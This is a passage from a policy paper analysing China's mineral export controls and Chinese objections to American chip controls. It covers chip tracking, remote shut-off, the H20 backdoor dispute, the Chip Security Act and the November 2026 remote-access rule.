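Events since the paper came out in February 2025 have supported much of it. It predicted that rerouting would blunt the December 2024 mineral bans, as happened with antimony. It also identified restrictions on rare earth magnets as the most dangerous next step, because no supply chain outside China could make up for the loss. China restricted the magnets in April 2025, and some car factories stopped production within weeks.

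The paper was less accurate about enforcement. It described China as probably unable to enforce its mineral ban in third countries, but Beijing can do a good deal of enforcement without policing traders abroad. It has since sharply cut exports to Thailand and Mexico by putting pressure on sellers at home, and it now collects detailed information on foreign buyers.

China's leverage has begun to erode, but governments are paying for much of that erosion. High interest rates and low mineral prices had already hurt new mines and refineries outside China, as *Rocks vs. Chips* noted. A Chinese producer that expands output can push the price below what a newcomer needs to survive. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, for ten years. If the market price is $70, the government pays the remaining $40, so the mine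 can stay open even when cheap Chinese exports push the price down.

The guarantee does not solve the most urgent problem, which is the supply of dysprosium and terbium. China requires export licences for these two metals but not for neodymium and praseodymium, and the ore at MP Materials' mine contains little of them. Lynas, an Australian company, began separating both at its Malaysian plant in 2025, but in small quantities. MP Materials also plans to make far fewer magnets than China exports. It plans to produce 10,000 tonnes a year after it opens a second factory, due to start up in 2028, whereas China exported 6,100 tonnes in August 2025 alone.

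Stockpiles can work faster, at least for metals that industry uses in small amounts. Even at the record price of April 2026, a year's supply of gallium for American factories would cost about $35 million, a trivial sum for a government. But that much gallium is hard to find for sale when Chinese licensing discourages sales for storage. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals for manufacturers. A reserve like that could keep factories running during a dispute of several months, and most of China's leverage in 2025 came from shortages of about that length.

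Substitution is slower because manufacturers have to redesign and test their products first. Some carmakers already sell electric cars with motors that have no permanent magnets, and magnet makers can use less dysprosium, but a motor without magnets is often larger or less efficient. Most companies will make these changes only if they expect the shortages to return, so China may encourage them to continue by suspending its controls only for short periods.

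China's dependence on foreign chip technology will probably take longer to end. The smallest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but manufacturers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built their own prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

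Dysprosium oxide from a new refinery outside China in 2030 will be as good as today's Chinese oxide, but a Chinese chip that matches today's best processor in 2030 will be several years behind if Nvidia and its suppliers keep improving theirs. Stockpiled AI chips also become outdated, while most metals stay useful in storage. Chipmaking machines last longer than chips, and *Rocks vs. Chips* points out that slow and piecemeal American controls gave China time to stock up before they took effect.

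But China can weaken American leverage without matching the best chips. It can use more of its weaker chips for the same task, pay more for electricity and write more efficient software. The paper predicted that China would take this route while its chip industry developed. The United States has no such partial remedy for a missing magnet, because a motor designed around one will not run without it. China's leverage therefore works faster in a crisis, but over a decade it is easier to escape than American leverage. This gives Beijing a reason to seek concessions in the next few years, before the new refineries and magnet factories open.

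## China's objections to chip tracking and remote shut-off

A country that sells gallium has little control over it after delivery, but the maker of an AI chip could keep some control because a chip can store secret keys, run code and respond to messages. On-chip controls would use these abilities to enforce export rules after a sale. American lawmakers want to track chips to catch smugglers, while Chinese regulators say the same technology could threaten anyone in China who owns an American chip.

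### How on-chip controls would work

A location check measures how long a server at a known place takes to get a reply from a chip. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the greatest possible distance is:

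(10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, because a reply from about 3,800 km away would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

A slow reply proves much less, because a reply after 60 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from Singapore over a congested network. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot prove that it is in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That might not distinguish a data centre in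 Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

An expiring licence also limits use. It is a small digital file, signed by the issuer, that identifies the chip and gives an end date. The chip's firmware checks the file, and when the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new licence. The issuer can refuse to renew it if the owner has resold the chip or won't say where the chip is.

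A chip with remote disabling runs normally until it receives a signed command to stop. The issuer of the command doesn't have to wait for a licence to expire, so remote disabling gives the chip's owner the least warning.

| Function | What an outside party gains | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Rough knowledge of where the chip is | Secrecy about its location |
| Expiring licence | The power to stop the chip by refusing renewal | Assurance that it will work after the end date |
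| Remote disabling | The power to stop the chip at any time | Assurance that it will work tomorrow |

Chinese officials have treated chip tracking and remote shut-off as a single danger, most prominently with Nvidia's H20, although a location check alone doesn't let anyone turn a chip off.

### The H20 summons

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales, the company was summoned by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal security.

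To explain its suspicion, the CAC said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in advanced chips sold abroad, a reference to the proposed Chip Security Act. It also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

American policy gave the regulator some grounds for concern. On July 23 the White House had published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification to ensure advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". Two days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use them to control devices or collect data.

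The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant provisions as Articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively. Each lets officials who find a significant security risk summon the company and require it to fix the problem. The three articles deal with network operators and companies that process data, so they fit awkwardly with a company that sells chips. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better because it covers companies that fail to deal with security defects in their products, but its maximum fine for a company was only 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

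A formal cybersecurity review was a greater danger to Nvidia than the summons, which was not itself a penalty. The CAC had opened such a review into Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023. Micron failed within two months, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. Many private companies became wary of Micron too. The CAC did not publish the technical details of the problems it said it had found.

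Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported a spokesperson's statement that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post opposing kill switches in principle, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia thus largely agreed with the CAC that a remote shut-off would be a security weakness.

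The CAC published very little evidence. It named neither the American experts nor a specific vulnerability, and it released no test of an H20. The experts reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and shut-off technology was mature, which doesn't show that Nvidia had put it in the H20. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, so it did not apply to the H20s then on sale.

### Purchases and the benefit to Chinese chipmakers

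Chinese officials soon moved from asking questions to discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government or national security work. Reuters reported that officials had asked Tencent, ByteDance and other companies why they needed it when they could buy Chinese chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

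Some observers concluded that the security concerns were raised mainly to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. The Ministry of State Security's warning supports this view, since it recommended that people in sensitive positions use domestically developed chips and operating systems. American officials had also given Beijing an industrial reason to discourage companies from buying the H20, whether or not it had a backdoor. According to Geopolitechs, Bessent and Lutnick had described it as a "fourth-generation" chip and suggested that selling it would limit Huawei's growth in China.

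The RTX Pro 6000D is stronger evidence. According to the Financial Times, regulators acted after concluding that Chinese processors were now comparable to the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed China to buy. That judgment concerns performance and supply, and has little to do with whether anyone can track a chip. China also hasn't shut Nvidia out completely. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips in general contained a remote shut-off, they would probably not have allowed purchases on that scale.

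But the security concern had some basis. Congress was considering a tracking law, and the White House had endorsed the idea a week before the summons. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American agents had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were not in Nvidia's chips, but the report showed that the US government was willing to track this equipment covertly. The first notices also focused on government and security work, as one would expect if Chinese officials were worried about sabotage or spying.

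Officials most likely had a real security concern and applied it more widely than their evidence justified. Security can explain why a ministry or a power company should avoid the H20, but it does little to explain why officials would press a video app to buy Huawei chips. The desire to build up a domestic industry explains that better. The two motives are hard to separate because domestic chips are Beijing's answer to both foreign backdoors and foreign export controls.

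### The Chip Security Act

The bill that the CAC cited in its complaint had not advanced in Congress at the time. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and there was a similar bill in the Senate. The House bill would have required "security mechanisms" in high-end chips to detect smuggling or exploitation.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether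 a chip had been illegally diverted, as far as practicable and with techniques that were feasible when the law passed.

The main options are inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). None of these would disable a chip, and only location signals would need the chip to do anything. The bill therefore gives some support to the CAC's warning about tracking but little to its warning about remote shut-off.

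A Chinese buyer might still worry that a location function would lead to others. Nvidia controls the firmware on its chips, so it could in principle add functions through an update, and a later law could order it to. That is a reason to distrust any foreign chip with updatable firmware, whether or not Congress passes this bill.

American chipmakers objected for different reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that he recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

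Nvidia's plans make the association's position harder to defend. On November 30 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explained that it uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. Voltgrid News found that Nvidia had given no start date.

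Nvidia can evidently estimate where its chips are, which partly vindicates the American experts whom the CAC cited. That doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden from the owner, and Fleet Intelligence is software that data centre operators knowingly install.

In July 2026, reports said that senators would add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, along with two other bills on China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

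The Chinese embassy in Washington answered all three bills in a single statement. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Liu Chang, accusing the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology and warning against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu argued that markets and companies' own choices had created those supply chains. The quoted remarks do not mention backdoors, tracking or the security of Chinese data. A year after the CAC cited one of the bills as a cybersecurity threat, the embassy treated it as another trade restriction. Beijing may not have dropped the security argument, since a diplomat responding to three bills at once would probably choose the complaint that fits most of them.

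Support in Congress grew in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the three measures for the first time on December 3. Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the NDAA.

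As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is close to passing but is not yet law. Congressional leaders have yet to publish the final text of the NDAA, and both chambers must still vote on it, though Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. The current version of the act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Chinese buyers may not know for months after it passes whether their chips will have to report a location.

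### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Location checks can't stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, which is one of Washington's main concerns. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a customer in Beijing uses it. Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips this way until November 2026, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

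The rule that took effect on November 19 regulates data centres instead of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

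"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the calculation is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese company could therefore rent about 760 H200s from one data centre before the rule applied. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

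Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule has no de minimis level, so it covers American chips even inside a foreign-made server, and that it also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. For example, a Malaysian company that bought 2,000 H200s for local customers would need an American licence to later rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, even though the chips would stay in the same building and neither party is American.

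Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. The rule exempts access used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in shops and on video apps, but operators must report that access. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

MOFCOM replied on November 17. Its spokesperson accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said the rule departed from what Xi and Trump had agreed. The ministry asked for talks but threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as Global Times reported. MOFCOM did not specify the countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

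The timing suggests that the threat was partly a bargaining position. The ministry made it two days before the rule took effect and just before Trump's visit to Shenzhen. Washington went ahead with the rule, yet MOFCOM extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Beijing has another reason to wait until the licensing deadline in February, because it will not know before then how many data centres will get licences to keep serving Chinese customers.

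MOFCOM's description of the rule as interference in other countries' trade is fair, as the Malaysian example shows. Its warning about the global chip supply is harder to assess. The rule may slow shipments to the five countries that now need licences, but it mainly restricts who can use the chips. An operator that loses a Chinese customer can rent to someone else.

### "One-way transparency"

Chinese researchers have also objected to how much foreign companies must tell Washington in order to buy chips. In March 2026, Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticized a draft American rule for making government review "a largely one-way transparency requirement" (*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*).

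The phrase refers to paperwork, not chip tracking. According to press reports, the draft would have sorted buyers worldwide by the number of chips they wanted. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest rules. Larger buyers would have needed the US government's approval before applying for a licence. The paper predicted that these buyers would have to disclose the data centre's purpose, its business model, the customers renting its computing power and the design of the AI models it ran. For purchases of more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

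The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that month without issuing it. The complaint about it was written by academics, not the government, and relies on press reports for the draft's contents. But it is one of the more detailed Chinese criticisms of American oversight of chips, and parts of it also apply to the November rule, which requires data centres to find out who their customers are and where those customers' parent companies are headquartered.

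The paper argues that if small purchases required the Chip Security Act's location checks, American regulators could trace where even a European research institute's servers were and whether its chips were running. It presents inspections as a greater concern, warning that American officials might claim the right to enter data centres abroad and read their operating logs, which would turn these sites into American "enclaves" on foreign soil. For example, it says all the European sites of Nscale, a British company planning 200,000 GB300s for Microsoft, would have come under American scrutiny.

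The complaint that monitoring is "one-way" is more useful than a general objection to monitoring, because it suggests a remedy. If the problem is that only Washington gets information, the United States could offer some in return, or both sides could give the data to an independent body. The paper proposes neither. It also argues that foreign inspections violate the host country's sovereignty, an objection that would remain even if the disclosure went both ways.

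### Four kinds of objection

Chinese statements often combine several complaints, but most of them are about chip export controls. Only one is mainly about on-chip controls.

| Objection | Who has made it | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against China | MOFCOM, June 2026 | Chip export controls |
| Extraterritorial reach | Foreign ministry and MOFCOM, November 2026 | Chip export controls, especially limits on renting chips abroad |
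| Disruption of supply chains | Embassy, July 2026; MOFCOM, November 2026 | Chip export controls, though the embassy was also answering the Chip Security Act |
| Loss of control over equipment already owned | CAC, July 2025 | On-chip controls |

MOFCOM made the charge of discrimination most directly in June 2026, when it urged Washington to end its "discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The United States had moved to close loopholes in its chip controls. Those controls do single out China and a few other countries, and the November rule does so by where a company is headquartered. The charge is weaker against the Chip Security Act, which would cover advanced chips sent to any foreign country. Although the Act's purpose is to keep chips out of China, a data centre in France would face the same checks as one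 in Shenzhen.

When Beijing complains of "long-arm jurisdiction", it is disputing another country's right to regulate outside its own borders. Location checks raise the same question when an American agency uses them to monitor a server in Malaysia, as the Fudan paper recognized, but in that case Malaysia has a stronger claim to object than China.

The supply-chain objection is a weak argument against on-chip controls. A location check might make a chip more expensive or delay its launch, but it doesn't stop a lawful buyer from receiving it. An expiring licence or a remote shut-off could instead disrupt supply by disabling chips that a company already relies on. That concern is closer to the CAC's complaint than to the embassy's.

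The CAC's objection would remain even if Washington lifted all its export controls, because it concerns what a foreign party can do to a chip after someone in China has bought it. For example, a bank that runs its fraud checks on American chips would be at risk if anyone could switch them off. Freer trade would increase this risk because more chips would be sold.

The strength of the objection depends on what the control does and how the chip reached China. The objection is strongest against remote disabling and nearly as strong against expiring licences, since both let an outsider stop equipment that the owner has paid for. It is weaker against a location check, which reveals where a chip is but leaves the owner in control of it. The owner of a smuggled chip has little basis for objecting that a location check reveals the smuggling. A company that bought an H20 legally has a better case,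 because the check would keep reporting on a chip that Washington had already allowed it to buy.

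## What China's practice implies about its objections

China's own conduct weakens some of its objections much more than others. Its mineral controls have discriminated between countries, applied outside China and disrupted supply chains, which is what Chinese officials accuse American chip controls of doing. But the mineral controls have not given anyone the power to switch off equipment after a sale, which is the main danger Chinese regulators see in on-chip controls.

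### The Chinese measures side by side

The table compares six measures China has taken since 2023. "Power after delivery" means what China can do about goods a foreign buyer already has.

| Measure | Trigger | Foreign reach | Disclosure demanded | Tracking | Link to chips | Power after delivery | Traded away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium and graphite licences, 2023 | Dutch and US chip rules | Limits on resale | End user and end use | Possible end-use checks | Direct, except for graphite | Can refuse the next licence | No |
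| Ban on mineral sales to the US, December 2024 | US chip rules | Resale of Chinese goods from any country | Stricter checks for graphite | Nothing new | Direct | Liability for resale | Yes, until January 27, 2027 |
| Rare earth licences, April 2025 | US tariffs | Limits on resale | Technical details and sometimes production data | Sales database in China; exporter's report after delivery | Through chipmaking machines | Can refuse the next licence | No, but some licences are easier to get |
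| Announcement No. 61, October 2025 | US Affiliates Rule | Foreign-made goods and resale, worldwide | Licence documents and Chinese share of value | Declarations along the supply chain | Special review for advanced chips and AI | Licence needed for re-export | Yes, until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on military-related sales to Japan, January 2026 | Remarks on Taiwan | Resale of Chinese goods from any country | Proof of end users | Nothing new | Gallium, in practice | Liability for resale | No |
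| Listing of MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, June 2026 | Pentagon list of Chinese companies | Transfers from any country | None | Nothing new | Through rare earths | Liability for transfers | No |

All six measures reach abroad in some way. China has traded away only two of them, both of which followed an American export control within days. None of the six lets MOFCOM do anything to the goods themselves. The ministry can threaten a dealer in Rotterdam with penalties or refuse the next shipment, but it can't make the metal already in the dealer's warehouse any less useful.

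### The inconsistency argument

Critics who call China's position hypocritical are relying on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. China objects to American chip controls because they single out countries, apply outside American territory and disrupt supply chains.
2. China's own mineral controls have these features.
3. A government that objects to a feature on principle does not use it.
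4. China's objections are therefore not objections of principle.

China's controls apply abroad, and MOFCOM hardly disputes it. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, paraphrased the ministry as asking, in posts on October 16, 2025, why China shouldn't exercise long-arm jurisdiction if the United States does. A ministry that argues this can't easily object to American rules merely because they apply abroad, though it can still object that they go too far.

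Whether China's own controls discriminate is harder to settle. Its export bans on the United States and Japan name those countries, but its rare earth rules of April and October 2025 name none. Cui Fan, a trade scholar who sits on a MOFCOM expert group, argues in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that this makes China's system less discriminatory than the American one. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, saw the October rules as an escalation. By Cui's account, Doshi argued that an equivalent American rule would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with American technology. Cui replied by asking whether Washington would prefer China to rank countries by risk and refuse the worst-ranked, as the United States does.

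An export control that names no country discriminates less, but it also burdens buyers whose governments did nothing to provoke it. China's April 2025 licensing requirements disrupted carmakers in several countries partly because they covered exports to every country.

Cui also compares the scale of the two systems. In October 2025 China's control list had 82 names, while the American Entity List had more than 1,100 from mainland China alone. Between 2018 and 2023, American officials refused licences for $545 billion of exports to China. That sum may overstate the lost trade, since companies can apply to sell more than their customers end up buying, but the American controls are still larger in scale. The difference supports a complaint about excess, which is roughly what "abuse" implies, although MOFCOM has never said how much is too much. It gives less support to the complaint about long-arm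 jurisdiction, which is about a type of rule rather than how widely it is used.

The argument's weakest premise is that a government with a principled objection to a measure would never use it. A government can want low tariffs everywhere and still answer a foreign tariff with its own. Its conduct casts doubt on its commitment to the principle only if it acts without provocation or continues after the provocation ends. The argument also can't show that China's objections are wrong. If an American rule treats a Malaysian data centre unfairly, it does so whether or not China restricts dysprosium exports.

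### Are China's controls answers to an earlier wrong?

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that suffers a wrong may suspend some of its own obligations to the state responsible. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the wrong ends. China can justify its restrictions on this basis only if the American chip controls are wrongful, and Washington says national security justifies those controls.

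Chinese experts use this defence more readily than officials do. In October 2025, Chinese and American experts and former officials held unofficial talks in Beijing. The Chinese side described that year's rare earth measures as reciprocal responses to American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Cui defends the October rules in the same way.

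In a single set of remarks that month, MOFCOM called China's new port fees on American ships "necessary acts of passive defense" but its rare earth rules "normal actions". A Xinhua commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls* denied that the rules were a "tactical countermeasure", and the People's Daily wrote that they targeted no country. These claims are hard to reconcile with the experts' defence, because normal regulation needs no earlier wrong to justify it. The ministry has not explained its choice of words, but officials may have avoided "countermeasure" because it would invite questions about whether the rules were proportionate and commit China to lifting them if Washington lifted its own.

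China's port fees were closely reciprocal, because they answered an American fee on ships with a fee on ships. Among the mineral measures, the December 2024 ban was the most reciprocal, because it responded to an American package of chip controls and named only the United States. The 2023 licences were less reciprocal because they applied to every destination, though they affected the United States and the Netherlands most.

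Announcement No. 61 copied the American 50 percent ownership rule within ten days but applied it to buyers in every country. China had also been preparing such powers for years, as Cui concedes, citing a 2019 Communist Party decision to speed up work on applying Chinese law abroad. This preparation doesn't rule out reciprocity, since a country can prepare a response before it needs one, but it does mean that the American rule explains only the timing.

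The April 2025 licences are harder to defend because they went beyond a matching response. China announced them on the same day that it matched Washington's 34 percent tariff with its own. The Japanese case is harder still, because it began with remarks about Taiwan.

Cui argues that reciprocity is flexible and need not be equal in scale or amount. This makes the defence hard to refute but less informative, since almost any measure that follows a foreign provocation would qualify. Under a stricter test, reciprocity explains China's direct responses to American export controls fairly well, but not the April licences or the restrictions on Japan, both of which remain in force.

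### Objections as bargaining positions

China may instead object in order to win concessions. If so, its complaints should grow louder before negotiations and fade once Washington makes a concession, and it should accept better chips when Washington offers them.

China's public statements partly fit the view that its objections are a way to build leverage. MOFCOM made a threat over the November 2026 rule on renting chips, then extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension showed "goodwill and flexibility" in the talks. Participants in the unofficial dialogue also acknowledged in their joint text that a tough stance can be a way to build leverage.

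China's response to offers of chips fits its objections less well. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 soon after Washington agreed to allow them. In 2026 the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the stronger H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump said China had held back because it wanted to develop its own chips.

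The Fudan researchers put more of the blame on the American terms. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing may have been holding out for a better offer. But if its complaints were only a bargaining tactic, it would have had a strong reason to take some of those 750,000 chips while it waited.

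### An objection to dependence

In his 2020 speech, Xi called for making other countries more dependent on China. Beijing therefore does not object to dependence as a general principle, regardless of who holds the power.

A narrower objection is more plausible, namely that China does not want to depend on any foreign supplier. If so, it would likely limit its purchases of foreign chips even when Washington permits them, pay extra for domestic substitutes, and be wary of a neutral international body with power over its chips.

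The first two predictions have held up well. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Chinese regulators have tied some imports of foreign chips to purchases of domestic ones, at a ratio of 70 to 30. Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. The Fudan researchers doubt that China will build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it sees as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure".

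American policy gave Beijing good reason for this caution. Cui thinks that in July and August 2025 Beijing stopped hoping for looser chip controls and began to stress chip security and the protection of its own chipmakers. That August, Representative John Moolenaar proposed letting China buy chips only slightly better than its own, to keep its total computing power below 10 percent of America's. Such a plan gives China reason to look for other suppliers, even if American chips contain no backdoor.

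China's wish to avoid depending on other countries explains more of its conduct than bargaining does, but that is China's own interest, and other countries have no reason to respect it as a principle. They want the same independence from Chinese magnets, and China's licensing rules make that harder by discouraging them from stockpiling.

### On-chip controls as a separate security problem

If China's security objection is genuine, it should continue after Washington allows sales and weaken when a supplier can show that a chip has no hidden controls. It should also be shared by people with no stake in China's trade disputes.

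The CAC, China's internet regulator, raised its concerns about the H20 after Nvidia announced that sales would resume. The People's Daily then asked Nvidia for "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. That request suggests that evidence could in principle settle the matter. A commentary published by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) urged Washington not to "conflate prudent export control with hardware surveillance" and argued that trackers in shipments can help enforce export rules without intrusive chip designs.

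People outside the Chinese government share the concern. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief security officer compared a kill switch to a car dealer who "keeps a remote for your parking brake". But Nvidia has an interest in selling chips. The joint text of the unofficial dialogue is better evidence because its recommendation would bind both countries. American and Chinese participants agreed that 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, should have safeguards against providers that steal data or degrade performance. These safeguards would protect American customers of Huawei as much as Chinese customers of American firms.

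Some Chinese conduct counts against the security explanation. Regulators also discouraged purchases of another Nvidia chip because they judged domestic ones good enough. Cui calls on-chip governance in general a backdoor system and claims that the Chip Security Act would require a remote shutdown function. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 does not require one. The security objection can still be sound, whatever officials' motives are.

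The inconsistency argument fails against China's objection to remote shut-off because its second premise is false in that case. China's mineral controls can do great damage, but they can't disable products already in use. Suppose a motor factory in Stuttgart has a six-week stock of magnets when MOFCOM refuses its next licence. The factory has six weeks to find another supplier or change its design, and every motor it has already sold keeps running. Now suppose someone abroad sends a command that disables the American chips a data centre in Hangzhou bought legally. The data centre has no time to adapt, and any hospital or bank that relies on it loses the service immediately.

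China deserves little credit for this difference, because magnets cannot be switched off remotely, and so its mineral controls do not show whether it would refrain from using such a power. Connected Chinese products would be a better test. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, found that the Chinese maker of some of its electric buses could in theory stop them through the connection it used for software updates. The access was for maintenance, and there was no sign that Beijing had ordered anyone to misuse it. If Beijing ever gave such an order, it would undermine its own case against on-chip controls.

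The security objection is also narrower than Chinese statements sometimes imply. MOFCOM requires reports on how foreign buyers use controlled goods, so China can't easily object in principle to all reporting after a sale. It can still object to a chip that reports automatically to a foreign government, since its own system relies on documents that the buyer chooses to provide.

### Would China negotiate over AI hardware?

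No Chinese official has publicly proposed terms for hardware-based limits on AI, so any view of what China might accept must be inferred from its conduct and from what Chinese experts have said. Official talks with the United States have dealt with easier subjects. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

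Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) that it was "hard to imagine" close cooperation on governance while China faced American restrictions on hardware. Domino Theory found policy experts divided in 2026. Some argued that AI safety talks required looser chip controls, and others that the talks required the same or tighter ones.

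Events since then suggest that chip controls limit cooperation without preventing it. Beijing agreed to AI talks in May 2026 with the main chip controls still in place. That month Sun himself proposed more detailed joint work on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But a hardware agreement would require much more of China than a dialogue does.

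### Mutual obligations

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has given one of the clearest conditions. Cai favours exchanges on matters such as safety incidents and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". That would rule out some existing proposals. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss international cooperation at length but assume that democratic nations would agree on the rules, which would leave China subject to rules it had no part in writing.

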